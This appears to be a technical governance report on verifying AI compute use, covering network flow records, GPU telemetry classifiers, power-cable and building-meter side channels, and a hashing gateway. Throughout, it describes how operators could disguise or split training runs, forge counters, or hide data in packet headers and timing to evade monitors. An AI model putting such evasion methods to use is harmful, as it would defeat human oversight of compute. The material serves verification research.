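NVIDIA (2025), in *Next-Generation AI Factory Telemetry with NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet*, says that its Spectrum-X switches stream their measurements continuously for this reason. The claim that this helps operators prevent problems comes from the vendor, but engineers at Alibaba Cloud have independently found that slow readings understate traffic peaks. Their one-second averages showed peaks of up to 15 gigabits per second, although the true peaks were close to the full speed of the link.

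### Working out how the model is split

Alibaba Cloud rents out over 40,000 GPUs for training and, for privacy reasons, knows little about its customers' models. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company infers the structure of a job from the traffic at its network cards to find out which connections to test for faults. A large job can involve 128,000 physical and virtual network components, too many to check within a training step, which typically lasts 30 seconds.

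One of their examples is a job that trains eight copies of a model on 512 GPUs. The developer divides each copy's layers among eight servers, and the calculations within each layer among a server's eight GPUs. Each GPU communicates over the network with only nine others, presumably its seven counterparts in the other copies and its two neighbours in the sequence of layers.

The system first converts each network card's traffic into a pattern of frequencies. It then groups cards with similar patterns, because GPUs in the same position in different copies of the model do the same work on different data. The groups must be about equal in size, their typical size must divide the total number of cards evenly, and no group may contain two cards from the same server. If 512 cards form groups of eight, the job has eight copies of the model with 64 GPUs each. The system infers the order of the layers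 from small delays, since GPUs with earlier layers show the same burst of traffic sooner than those with later ones.

Between March and August 2024, the system found 4,816 network failures. About 98% of its alarms were correct, and it missed less than 1% of the failures. These results are only indirect evidence that it inferred the structure of the jobs correctly. Alibaba also had an easier task than an outside observer would have, because it knew which containers each customer had rented and the customers had no reason to disguise their traffic. A developer who put two copies of a model on the same server would already violate one of the grouping rules.

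SkeletonHunter is only partly independent of the training machines, because software in the customers' containers sends the test messages that reveal faults. *FlowPulse* (2025) uses no test messages. Each switch compares the traffic of one exchange with that of earlier ones and treats a deviation as a sign of a fault. In preliminary results for a network with 32 leaf switches (those connected directly to servers), this method identified a single faulty link with a corruption rate of 1.5%.

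Flow records add very little load to the run. If 4,096 GPUs each communicate with nine others, and each connection produces one 50-byte record per second, the whole cluster generates less than 2 MB per second. A separate management network can carry this easily, and no GPU has to wait for it. Alibaba needs only two servers to analyse the data from more than 40,000 network cards.

### Small computers inside the server

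A baseboard management controller is a small computer on a server's main board, with its own processor, software and usually network port. Administrators use it to restart or repair servers that no longer respond. It runs on standby power, so it can still report when the server is off but plugged in.

The controller typically reports temperatures, fan speeds, faults and power consumption. *Evaluating the Energy Measurements of the IBM POWER9 On-Chip Controller* (2023) says that power readings are usually available once per second or less often. That might be enough to detect a five-second training step, but it would not reveal the 0.3-second delay in the example. *DiG* (2018) mentions a faster IBM tool, which takes readings every 250 microseconds over a separate channel. Even slow readings can expose a crude lie, such as an operator's claim that a server is idle when it is drawing nearly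 full power.

The controller's sensors still work if someone takes over the server's operating system, but on many servers the operating system can change the controller's settings or install new firmware on it. A verifier would therefore have to read the controller through its own network port and make sure it accepts only signed firmware. *DiG* notes that the newer Redfish protocol fixes security vulnerabilities in the older one, IPMI.

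A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. NVIDIA's BlueField-3, for example, has 16 processor cores and 32 GB of memory (*SkimROOT*, 2025). Such cards can produce flow records, combine them on the card, and report the server's processor, memory and disk use (*A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs*, 2024). If the server figures come from the server's operating system, they are no more reliable than those from an ordinary host service.

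How much a BlueField card can record depends on its settings. In embedded mode, all server traffic on the card passes through the card's own processors, but in separated host mode, traffic can bypass them. *A Comprehensive Study on Optimizing Systems with Data Processing Units* (2023) calls separated host mode the most common, so many installed cards may not be set up for monitoring. *Performance Characteristics of the BlueField-2 SmartNIC* (2021) describes a restricted mode that limits what the server can do to the card. This mode would suit a verifier best, because BlueField-3 otherwise allows logins from the server it is supposed to monitor.

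A DPU in the traffic path could slow training if its processors can't keep up. Liu and colleagues say that an extra 10 microseconds per round trip can slow training by about 20%. A switch that only counts the data it forwards does not have this problem.

DPUs would also need to be on the links that carry the traffic to be recorded. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster with 800 GPUs, in which each server has eight network cards for traffic between GPUs and two for storage. A DPU on a storage link would record data being read and snapshots being saved, but not the gradients. Recording all the gradient traffic on this cluster with DPUs would require replacing 800 network cards.

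| Device | What it can report | If someone takes over the server | If the server is off | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Traffic between machines | The records survive, but the server can send misleading traffic | It shows that the server sends nothing | The makers of the switch and its software, and its administrator |
| DPU | Traffic through the card, and some figures about the server | The traffic records survive if the server cannot control the card | It reports only if the card still has power | The card's maker and its administrator |
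| Management controller | Power, temperature, faults | The readings survive if the server cannot change the firmware | It keeps reporting | The makers of the server and the controller's firmware |

Open software can reduce the need for trust but does not remove it. SAKURAONE's switches run SONiC, whose code anyone can read. A verifier would still have to check that the switches run this code and trust the Broadcom chips inside them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using hardware to authenticate the origin of such reports. A switch could sign its flow records with a secret key, which would show where the records came from but not whether some traffic had taken another route.

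SAKURAONE's telemetry is also read-only and runs over a separate channel. A similar arrangement could reassure operators who worry that a verifier's equipment might interfere with training.

### The same traffic from different models

Much of a run's traffic never reaches a switch. GPUs in the same server exchange data over fast local links, and developers usually keep the heaviest traffic there. *Rail-only* (2023) analyses a set-up in which the traffic from splitting individual layers among GPUs stays on these links and makes up over 75% of all data. *UB-Mesh* (2025) attributes as much as 97% of traffic to splitting layers and long texts. NVIDIA now sells racks that link 72 GPUs in this way, and a model trained within one such rack might leave no gradient exchange in the flow records.

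The traffic that does reach the switches gives only a rough idea of the model's size. In a ring of *n* machines, each machine sends

2(*n* − 1)/*n* × *S*

bytes per step, where *S* is the size of the gradients. For the four machines in the example, 30 GB per burst means that the gradients take up 20 GB. This could be a model with 10 billion weights and 2 bytes per gradient, or one with 5 billion weights and 4 bytes. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on training traffic, derives the traffic from the model and the training configuration, including how the developer divides the work. An observer who wants to go in the opposite direction has to guess most of these details.

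The records reveal even less about the training data, because the gradients are the same size whatever the text is about. If a developer replaced medical papers with weapons research, the bursts would look the same.

Storage traffic can strengthen the case that a job is training. Konishi and colleagues planned for a 70-billion-weight model on 256 GPUs, with several terabytes saved every hour. Operators have little reason to save so much when a model only answers users, though scientific simulations also save their state regularly.

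An operator can also disguise the traffic. In the example, the network is idle for four of every five seconds, and the machines could fill the gap with meaningless data. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that a state could tolerate training 20% slower to make training look like inference. They propose that inspectors briefly review the code of permitted jobs while recording their power use and network activity. Later readings should match this baseline. This test is harder to cheat, but the inspectors would have to be sure that the code they reviewed was the code running, and they would have to review it again after every major change.

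### Dividing a large job into small ones

Scher and Thiergart doubt that states could detect each other's frontier training runs by looking for very large jobs. A data centre under government control has "effectively one customer", which can divide a large run into small jobs that run in parallel or one after another. A provider with many independent customers can at least assume that most of their jobs are unrelated.

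Medium-sized jobs are not suspicious in themselves. On SAKURAONE, most jobs were small, but a few large ones used most of the GPU time. Medium-sized jobs used a larger share of that time later in the project, as the developers moved from initial training to refining the model. An operator who split a forbidden run into medium-sized jobs could claim to be refining a model too.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that a run split among a single provider's data centres is relatively easy to detect, because the provider can combine its records. Suppose an operator runs ten jobs on 1,000 GPUs each, and they combine their weights every 500 steps. At five seconds per step, they exchange data about every 42 minutes. Each job looks independent most of the time, but continuous records from the whole cluster would show all ten exchanging similar amounts of data at the same moments.

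Deciding which connections should count is harder. Nearly all machines in a cluster use the same storage, so an observer who grouped machines by any shared traffic would conclude that the cluster runs a single job. But ignoring storage traffic would leave a loophole, because one job could save its weights to storage and another could read them. The observer would see a large write followed by a read of the same size. That could indicate a divided run, but evaluating or fine-tuning a finished model produces the same pattern.

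Combined records are therefore most useful to a cloud provider monitoring its customers. If a state owns the switches, inspectors would have to check that nobody has altered the records and that no cable between two groups of machines bypasses the switches.

If an operator rents machines for a training run from several providers, no single provider has all the records. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that the amount of data and the internet addresses involved might still reveal the run, but expects this to be difficult unless providers share information. It also warns that newer training methods make evasion easier because the separate parts of a run need to exchange data less often. However, *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that an operator would struggle to find more than ten providers with enough capacity.

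Seferis and Fist are more optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*. They propose a detection method based on what cloud providers can realistically observe, and report that it efficiently detects the forms of evasion they analysed. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) notes that this depends on the provider being able to tell what kind of work each machine is doing. Flow records can help connect the parts of a divided run, but they are much weaker evidence of what each part computes.

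Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting the network than in interpreting its traffic. Inspectors would divide the cluster into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. A pod producing 100,000 tokens of text per second, at about 4 bytes each, would need only 3.2 megabits per second to send them. But the gradients of a model with 70 billion weights take up 140 GB at 2 bytes each, so sending them once at 10 megabits per second would take 31 hours.

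The limit has to be this strict because of the newer training methods. At 1 gigabit per second, sending the gradients would take only 19 minutes, fast enough for pods that exchange data every 42 minutes. But a limit of 10 megabits per second would also prevent the pod from serving images or video to many users.

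## Recognising training from GPU counters and electrical current

A rule that limits training but allows inference is enforceable only if someone can tell the two apart. Network records are weak evidence of what a GPU is computing. Its power draw, temperature and memory use reveal more, because training and inference use the chip in different patterns over time. A monitor can read these signals from counters built into the GPU or from a sensor on its power cable, without seeing any weights or data.

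### Nine counters, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran the broadest test of the built-in counters. Nvidia GPUs report these through a software library called NVML, and the researchers read nine of them once a second:

- how busy the processors and the memory are
- how much memory is in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processors and the memory
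- the data sent and received over the link to the CPU

The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that they had disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and the other 185 included video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle GPUs.

The classifier processes 30 seconds of readings at a time. It first turns them into 166 figures, such as the average power, the rise in memory use and how closely the power curve repeats itself after a few seconds. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies the readings, with each tree applying a series of yes-or-no tests to these figures. Because each tree is trained on a different random selection of the examples, the trees make different mistakes, and their combined vote is usually more accurate than any single tree.

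On held-out runs, the classifier classified 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. Its accuracy was practically the same with five-second windows.

The classifier also worked on GPU models it had not been trained on. After training on eight of the models, it was at least 99.4% accurate on the ninth. But many of the same programs had run on the other eight, so this test doesn't show how well it handles new programs. When Rahman and Tajdari instead withheld one ordinary program at a time, the average accuracy was 97.6%. A classifier trained on a single consumer GPU often classified fewer than half of the windows correctly on data-centre models.

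The disguises were a harder test. Over five rounds, the researchers devised new ones and retrained the classifier on them. To estimate how well it would handle an unanticipated disguise, they withheld each of the 20 families of disguise in turn when retraining the classifier. It recognized an average of 95.2% of the training in the 18 families that did not exploit knowledge of the classifier. The average across all 20 families was 92.2%, including the two "white-box" families, whose designers could study the classifier's inner workings.

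Detection rates varied widely around these averages. Five families had rates below 90%, and the two white-box families had rates of 87% and 43%. Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected every case, so a verifier would have good reason to keep its classifier secret and update it often.

The tests used at most eight GPUs in one machine, and the runs lasted less than three minutes on average. Disguised training was easier to detect on several GPUs than on one, with detection rates of at least 99.6%. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to remain distinctive because the GPUs communicate so much. That is plausible, but a run on thousands of GPUs also includes faults, restarts and long waits, which such short tests would rarely contain.

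### The work that training cannot skip

Unlike inference, training needs a backward pass. For each layer, this pass calculates how to change the layer's weights and what error to pass back to the layer before. Each of these calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the layer's forward pass, so training on a batch takes about three times as many operations as inference on the same batch.

Rahman and Tajdari therefore consider energy the hardest signal to disguise. An operator can spread the work over more time or train less, but a model cannot learn without the extra computation.

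A power reading does not show how much text the GPU has processed, because training on one million tokens may use about as much energy as inference on three million. Of 286 non-training configurations tested on an H100 GPU, about 35% did an amount of arithmetic per byte of data moved that fell within the range typical of training. Some of the closest matches came from models reading long prompts. Changes in the readings over time are more useful, because training repeats the same cycle in every step.

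To test whether NVML reports power correctly, Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a meter and ran 49 workloads. In ordinary use, an extra watt in the NVML reading corresponded to 0.97 watts at the wall, so the counter was accurate when nobody interfered with it. Some of the disguises kept the CPU unusually busy, which didn't show up in NVML but raised the gap between the two readings from about 70 or 80 watts to around 200. Checking the GPU's counter against an external meter could therefore expose some disguises that the counter alone would miss.

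### Why most alarms could be false

In the experiment, about 97% of the windows that the classifier flagged really were training. But training also made up most of the data, and secret training would presumably be much rarer. Suppose a verifier monitors 100,000 GPUs, of which 1,000 are secretly training and 99,000 are doing permitted work other than training. In one 30-second window, the classifier would raise

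- 98.9% of 1,000, or 989 correct alarms
- 3.06% of 99,000, or about 3,029 false alarms.

Only a quarter of the alarms would be right, although the classifier would still judge 97% of the GPUs correctly. In general, if a fraction *p* of the GPUs is training, the classifier recognizes a fraction *r* of them and it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, the share of correct alarms is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

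To make 90% of the alarms in this example correct, the verifier would have to reduce *f* from 3.06% to about 0.11%. The classifier gives a probability for each window, so the verifier could require a higher probability before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more training.

The verifier could also wait for several alarms in a row from the same GPU before acting. How much this helps depends on why the classifier makes mistakes. The table compares two extremes, one where every error is independent of the last and one where the classifier misjudges the same permitted workloads every time.

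| Alarms in a row | Correct, if errors are independent | False, if errors are independent | False, if the same GPUs always cause them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 989 | 3,029 | 3,029 |
| 2 | 978 | 93 | 3,029 |
| 3 | 967 | 3 | 3,029 |

If errors were independent, a minute and a half of readings would nearly solve the problem. Real errors are probably somewhere between independent and perfectly correlated, because a program that resembles training now is likely to resemble it 30 seconds later. The same program may also run on thousands of GPUs at once, so a single update to a company's inference software could set off thousands of false alarms that last all day. Training can also keep going undetected, since a disguise that works against the classifier once will often work again.

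Repetition can therefore filter out brief fluctuations, but someone has to investigate the alarms that remain. It would make sense to investigate by job rather than by GPU. If flow records show that 900 of the suspicious GPUs exchange data with each other, they may need only one investigation. Once the verifier confirms that a program is harmless, it can add recordings of that program to the classifier's examples.

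More detailed measurements might prevent some errors, but they can greatly slow the workload. WAVE, another system from 2026, distinguishes types of inference using 24 performance counters for each GPU operation. It reads them with Nsight Compute, a profiler that Nvidia designed for debugging. According to Rahman and Tajdari, this adds between 1,200% and 5,300% to the running time, so even at the lower end, a 90-day run would take over three years. They put WAVE's accuracy at 87% to 93%, but that is for telling types of inference apart, not for detecting training.

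A verifier could limit the delay by profiling only one training step in 10,000, which would add at most about half a percent to the training time if switching the profiler on and off took no time. But the operator would notice the slow steps and might behave differently during them. Rahman and Tajdari found that reading NVML once a second did not measurably slow runs in tests on up to eight GPUs.

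### Three conditions for trusting the counters

All these results assume that the readings are genuine, but an operator who controls the host can make the software return any numbers it likes. Rahman and Tajdari set three conditions for using the counters in that case:

1. **A protected path for reading them.** The monitor has to obtain the values from a part of the chip or its firmware that the operator's software cannot alter.
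2. **Signed transmission.** The hardware signs each reading with a secret key. The signed message also has to include a fresh random number, so that the operator can't send an old recording of permitted work.
3. **Verified monitoring software.** The machine has to prove that it started the approved software. Otherwise, the operator could install a classifier that calls everything inference.

A system that met only some of these conditions would be easy to defeat, for example by changing a reading before the hardware signs it. All three also depend on secure firmware, which is one of the less certain layers of trust. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log of its use, and that an administrator can reset, forge or suppress its counters.

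### Timing a GPU's answers

Monfared and colleagues looked for measurements that would still be useful if the verifier trusted neither the host nor the GPU. Their verifier sends the GPU a problem, checks the answer and uses its own clock to measure how long the answer took. A GPU that is busy with other work should take longer. They tried four kinds of problem:

- **Hash puzzles**, in which the GPU tries many inputs until it finds one whose hash is below a set limit. This occupies many processors and much of the memory's bandwidth.
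- **Matrix puzzles**, which use the tensor cores, the parts of the GPU that do most of the work in AI models.
- **Delay functions**, long chains of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't shorten the chain.
- **Memory tests**, in which the verifier fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data and later asks for a hash that depends on it.

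It takes many hash puzzles to learn anything because solving time depends on luck. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the GPU needs 1/*p* attempts on average, and the standard deviation of the solving time roughly equals its mean. Even after 100 puzzles, the measured average would typically be off by about 10%. Delay functions take a much more predictable amount of time.

The memory test gave the clearest result. On an H100 with a 60 GB block of random data, answers to the verifier's queries took over 350 milliseconds longer if the data was in the host's memory instead of the GPU's. When the researchers ran a language model with 72 billion weights on the same GPU, part of the block had to move to the host to make room. The verifier would notice this from the delay the next time it queried the data.

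In these experiments, the verifier made requests at random intervals of up to two minutes, which had almost no effect on the GPU's speed. However, the random data has to stay in memory the whole time. At the 14 bytes per weight of a typical training snapshot, 60 GB could hold over 4 billion weights and their optimizer state. Developers would be very reluctant to give up that much memory during a large run, so the test seems better suited to GPUs that are supposed to be idle or to run only small models. The other three kinds of problem run continuously and noticeably slow the GPU's normal work.

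Monfared and colleagues ran these problems alongside inference, not training. Their results therefore show that a GPU is busy or that its memory is full, but not what it is doing. The team also did not set thresholds for raising an alarm or calculate how often alarms would be false. A correct answer does not prove which GPU produced it, because another GPU of the same model could have computed it just as quickly.

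### A coil around the power cable

A sensor outside the GPU can work without relying on the GPU's software or the readings the GPU reports. If the verifier owns the sensor, its measurements also do not depend on a management controller's firmware.

Power readings alone can reveal something about the type of work a GPU is doing. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* (2026) tested this on a single GPU, with no attempt to disguise the work. It used a one-class verifier, which learns from examples of only one kind of activity and measures how much new readings differ from them. The examples were power readings from training Llama language models. Readings from training Qwen, another family of language models, were close to these examples, while readings from inference and from training ResNet-50, an image model, were further away. Readings from BERT, an older type of language model, were near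 the boundary. The pattern is therefore not unique to Llama, but there is no sharp line between training a modern language model and training a similar model. The readings came from the GPU's telemetry, so the method would also depend on the operator being unable to forge them.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used an external sensor instead. They put a Rogowski coil, a loop that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, around the power cable of an H200 GPU and took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. They recorded 17 language models during training and inference, along with 25 non-AI workloads. A random forest distinguished training, inference and non-AI workloads with 97% accuracy for language models that were not in its training data.

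The weight update was the most recognizable part of training. Its speed depends mainly on how fast the GPU can move data to and from memory, so the processors do less work and the current dips briefly. Detecting this takes far fewer than 10 million readings a second, as accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tested the classifier on four disguises, each time after it had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only between 48% and 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that searched for the brief dip during a weight update raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises also reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%.

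A similar disguise reduced detection to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment. Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that faster readings explain the difference. They may be right, but the two experiments also used different programs and recording lengths. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite the earlier study's average for unseen disguises as 98.2%, when it was 92.2%.

The recordings were also simpler than real use. Every training recording contained at least one complete weight update. The inference recordings contained only prompt processing (prefill), whereas a real service also generates text (decode), which uses the GPU differently.

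### Comparing a GPU with its declared work

A classifier that recognises training has to learn from examples, and new disguises may not resemble any of them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) therefore tests whether a GPU is running its declared workload instead of trying to recognise training. The operator declares what the GPU will run, the verifier records the current during that work, and a monitor later raises an alarm if the current looks different from the recording. Scher and Thiergart had proposed comparing against a baseline in this way, but Kimpson found no earlier experiment that had tried it with an external sensor.

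The experiment also used a Rogowski coil on an H200 and produced 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared activities were processing prompts, generating text and idling. An isolation forest learned what was normal from recordings of these three activities. This method repeatedly splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate each reading from the rest. Unusual readings need fewer splits and get a higher score.

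Kimpson set the threshold for an unusual score so that 95% of a separate set of recordings of declared work scored below it. The monitor examined current in five-second windows, each starting one second after the last, and raised an alarm if three of five successive windows scored above the threshold. Neighbouring windows share four of their five seconds, so the three high scores are not independent.

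On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 short periods of training within the declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, usually within three seconds, though an alarm was already active when 47 of them began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That is a good result for one GPU, but at the same rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour. The true rate is also uncertain because the GPU was idle for most of those 8.8 hours and generated text for less than half an hour. Even with no false alarms while it generated text, the true rate for that activity could be as high as six an hour.

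The method fails if the reference recordings are incomplete, and the consequences depend on which recordings are missing:

| Used to learn what is normal | Used to set the threshold | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, text generation, idle | Text generation, idle | Monitor detects all 188 periods | One false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Text generation only | Text generation only | Alarm already active for 164 of 188 periods | Alarm almost constantly active when idle |
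| Text generation only | Text generation, idle | Monitor misses all 188 periods | No false alarms |

The second case is a nuisance, but the verifier would quickly notice the problem. The third is more dangerous because a verifier who saw no alarms might think that everything was in order. The monitor had been fitted without any recordings of idle GPUs, so it gave idle recordings very high scores. Including them when setting the threshold raised it so far that training no longer triggered an alarm.

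The same problem can occur if the reference recordings include training. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely, but still caught ordinary training. Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers supervise the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly test the monitor with known training. The training used in these tests should resemble hidden training as closely as possible, because an ordinary training run would not have revealed the fault.

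The recordings need to cover several days because the current changes even when the work stays the same. In a small side experiment, comparison with a reference recorded during a few minutes of text generation flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of text generation on other days.

An alarm only means that the GPU is doing something the operator has not declared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. This is reasonable if the rules require operators to declare everything, but a company that frequently changes its models or software would need new recordings each time. Kimpson tested only one small model, with 168 million weights, on one GPU, so it is unclear how many recordings a real data centre would need. The tests also left out the type of disguise that was hardest to detect in the two earlier studies.

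Kimpson applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to the new recordings. The one trained on examples of disguised training misclassified all the prompt processing as training. The other made this mistake only 2.4% of the time, but missed one of the hidden training runs completely. The new recordings came from the same type of GPU and sensor as the original ones, so even small differences in programs and equipment can make a classifier unreliable on new recordings.

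### One meter for the whole data centre

Putting a coil on every GPU would take a lot of work, and the verifier would have to protect each one from tampering. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) investigates whether a single meter on the building's supply could detect a large training run. In most large runs, the GPUs work in step, so the power draw of the whole data centre rises and falls with each cycle.

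If every cycle took exactly one second, a frequency analysis would show a sharp peak at one cycle per second. But stragglers and temperature changes make the rhythm drift, which blurs the peak. The researchers therefore used the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most plausible path through a series of uncertain readings. Here, that path follows the strong frequencies from moment to moment without making implausible jumps.

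In simulations, this method needed only two meter readings a second for five minutes to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. A verifier checking every five minutes would still get about three false alarms a day from a data centre with no secret training.

Seven of the eight disguises failed against this method. The eighth hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the verifier could still catch at least 87% of such runs by observing them for a day, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small training experiments, this disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to reach the same loss, and sometimes more than tripled it.

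These figures also show that repeated readings are not independent. A day contains 288 five-minute periods. If the method had an independent 27% chance of detecting training in each, it would raise about 78 alarms in a day, compared with about three if there were no training, and the verifier would almost never miss a run. But in the simulations, up to 13% of runs escaped detection, probably because some stayed hard to detect all day.

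No one has yet tested the method in a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power draw, and in their model the main workload accounted for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. They also assumed training cycles of roughly 0.7 to 2 seconds, while Liu and colleagues put a typical training step at 30 seconds. Shorter cycles within such a step might still be visible, but the simulations don't show this. Other programs with a similar rhythm would also trigger alarms.

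Power readings are less useful for measuring how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, explains why. The energy that a GPU needs for one operation depends on the number format, the values and the voltage, and an external meter can't measure any of these. A high reading could therefore come from a moderate number of operations that each use a lot of energy, or from a large number that each use little.

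Suppose the declared work uses a fraction *h* of the machine's capacity. An honest operator might need anything between *r*ₗₒ and *r*ₕᵢ units of energy for each declared operation, and a hidden operation needs at least *r*ₕ. Ignoring the energy used for cooling and other overhead, the hidden work that the meter cannot rule out, as a fraction of capacity, is at most

*h* × (*r*ₕᵢ − *r*ₗₒ) / *r*ₕ.

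If the declared work uses half the capacity at 1 to 1.4 units of energy per operation, and a hidden operation needs at least 0.8 units, the uncertainty in the declared work's energy use could conceal hidden work of up to 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.8, or 25% of capacity. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Measurements on A100 GPUs gave a worst-case limit on hidden work of 116% of capacity. The limit can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a number format that the GPU processes faster than the declared one. This worst case may not be achievable, but the researchers found a schedule that could hide at least 41%.

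The verifier can reduce this uncertainty by repeating the declared work under the same conditions and measuring the energy it uses. With this and the other restrictions the researchers considered, the limit fell to 5.9%. On 10,000 GPUs, that is still as much computation as 590 of them could do at full capacity.

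## A hashing gateway at the data centre's edge

Even with every restriction that Kimpson and colleagues considered, an operator could still hide work equal to 5.9% of a cluster's capacity from a power meter. Hidden work is of little use to an operator who can't get the results out of the building, so Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring all traffic between the data centre and the outside world. Their Secure Gateway Device, which so far exists only as a design, would hash this traffic and give the verifier only the hashes. The verifier could later pick any hash and demand the data behind it.

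The data centre's edge is a convenient place for a hashing gateway because little data crosses it. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that 200,000 GPUs answering users at full capacity would produce about 600 gigabits of edge traffic per second. The eight network links of a single StepFun server could carry more than twice that.

### One request through the gateway

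Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot. The packet with the question takes this route:

1. It arrives encrypted at the data centre's router. A front-end server decrypts it, as many data centres already do.
2. The Secure Gateway Device, which sits just behind this server, cleans the packet's headers. These contain the addresses and other information that the network needs for delivery.
3. The device hashes the contents, usually together with those of neighbouring packets.
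4. It holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule. The internal network then delivers it to the GPUs that run the model.
5. The hash travels to the verifier over a separate optical fibre. The operator receives a copy at practically the same moment, and both sides note the time.

The answer takes the same route in reverse. If the operator also encrypts its internal traffic, the device hashes the encrypted data, and the operator has to keep the keys to decrypt the records later. This approach doesn't work if security hardware hides the keys even from the operator. Cankaya says most frontier computing still runs on unencrypted internal networks, but expects Nvidia's newer products to make encryption more common.

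The device cleans traffic because network protocols let the sender choose parts of the headers and the timing of packets. An operator could use these choices to hide information in otherwise harmless traffic, and a hash of the contents would not reveal it. The device therefore sets unused padding to zero and replaces freely chosen values, such as port numbers, with random ones. It keeps a small table of the original and replacement values for each connection so that replies still reach the right program. To remove the sender's control over timing, it can send a fixed number of packets per connection in each interval, in a fixed order.

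### Random numbers that neither side controls

The replacement values must be unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess some of them might hijack a connection. But whoever generated them could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a coin-flip protocol.

The operator and the verifier each have a machine that picks a secret number and commits to it. After both have committed, the machines reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random as long as at least one side picks at random. A side that disliked the result could still refuse to reveal its number, but the other side would notice.

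The two machines produce these numbers in bulk ahead of time, and the gateway uses them in strict order, so no packet is delayed while a number is generated. Both sides also receive a copy of the cleaned traffic and can check that the gateway used the right numbers.

### Each side watches the other's hardware

A single chip that both sides trust would be a simpler design, but it may be impossible to build. Cankaya writes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states can both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that are hard to detect even with an electron microscope.

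In the gateway, each side instead relies on its own processors and watches the other's through passive optical splitters. A simple splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that part of the light crosses from one into the other. It has no electronics or software, and inspectors from both sides can examine it under a microscope. Combined with a component that lets light pass in only one direction, it copies a signal without providing any way to change the original.

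The verifier relies on the processor that computes the hashes, since false hashes would make the whole record useless. The operator worries that this processor, which reads confidential data, might send the verifier more than hashes. The operator therefore uses a splitter to copy everything that goes to the verifier, computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, and compares them with what was sent.

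The processor could still leak information through the timing of its messages or small changes in the light. To prevent this, the hashes pass through another device, controlled by the operator, that resends them with new timing. The operator's device might alter the hashes, so a splitter behind it returns a copy of its output to the verifier's processor.

The same method can protect the operator's ordinary traffic. If the verifier supplies the equipment that cleans the headers, all communication between the operator and its cluster passes through a rival's device, which might edit the contents. Cankaya suggests placing splitters before and after the device so that the operator can compare the two versions.

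These checks can detect that two devices disagree, but not the cause. A mismatch could be an attempt to cheat or a random hardware fault, so the two sides would need an agreed procedure for finding out which. They would also need a limit on faults, because the verifier's hardware could leak information a bit at a time through deliberate faults. Cankaya's open questions include how such a device could raise an alarm securely between hostile states.

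The hashes could also reveal very short messages. If a hash covered only one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash each of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a single specialized chip could guess meaningful sequences of nearly seven tokens within a month. They therefore recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing many packets together.

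### Who keeps the data

For their storage estimate, Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second all year. To find an upper limit, they also make the wasteful assumption that every token leaves in its own packet, wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting.

| Who stores it | What | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Hashes and their arrival times | 200 petabytes a year |
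| Operator | The original contents, any keys, and a list of the requests and answers behind each hash | 1,260 petabytes a year |
| Gateway | Connection tables, only while a connection is open | About 200 bytes per connection |

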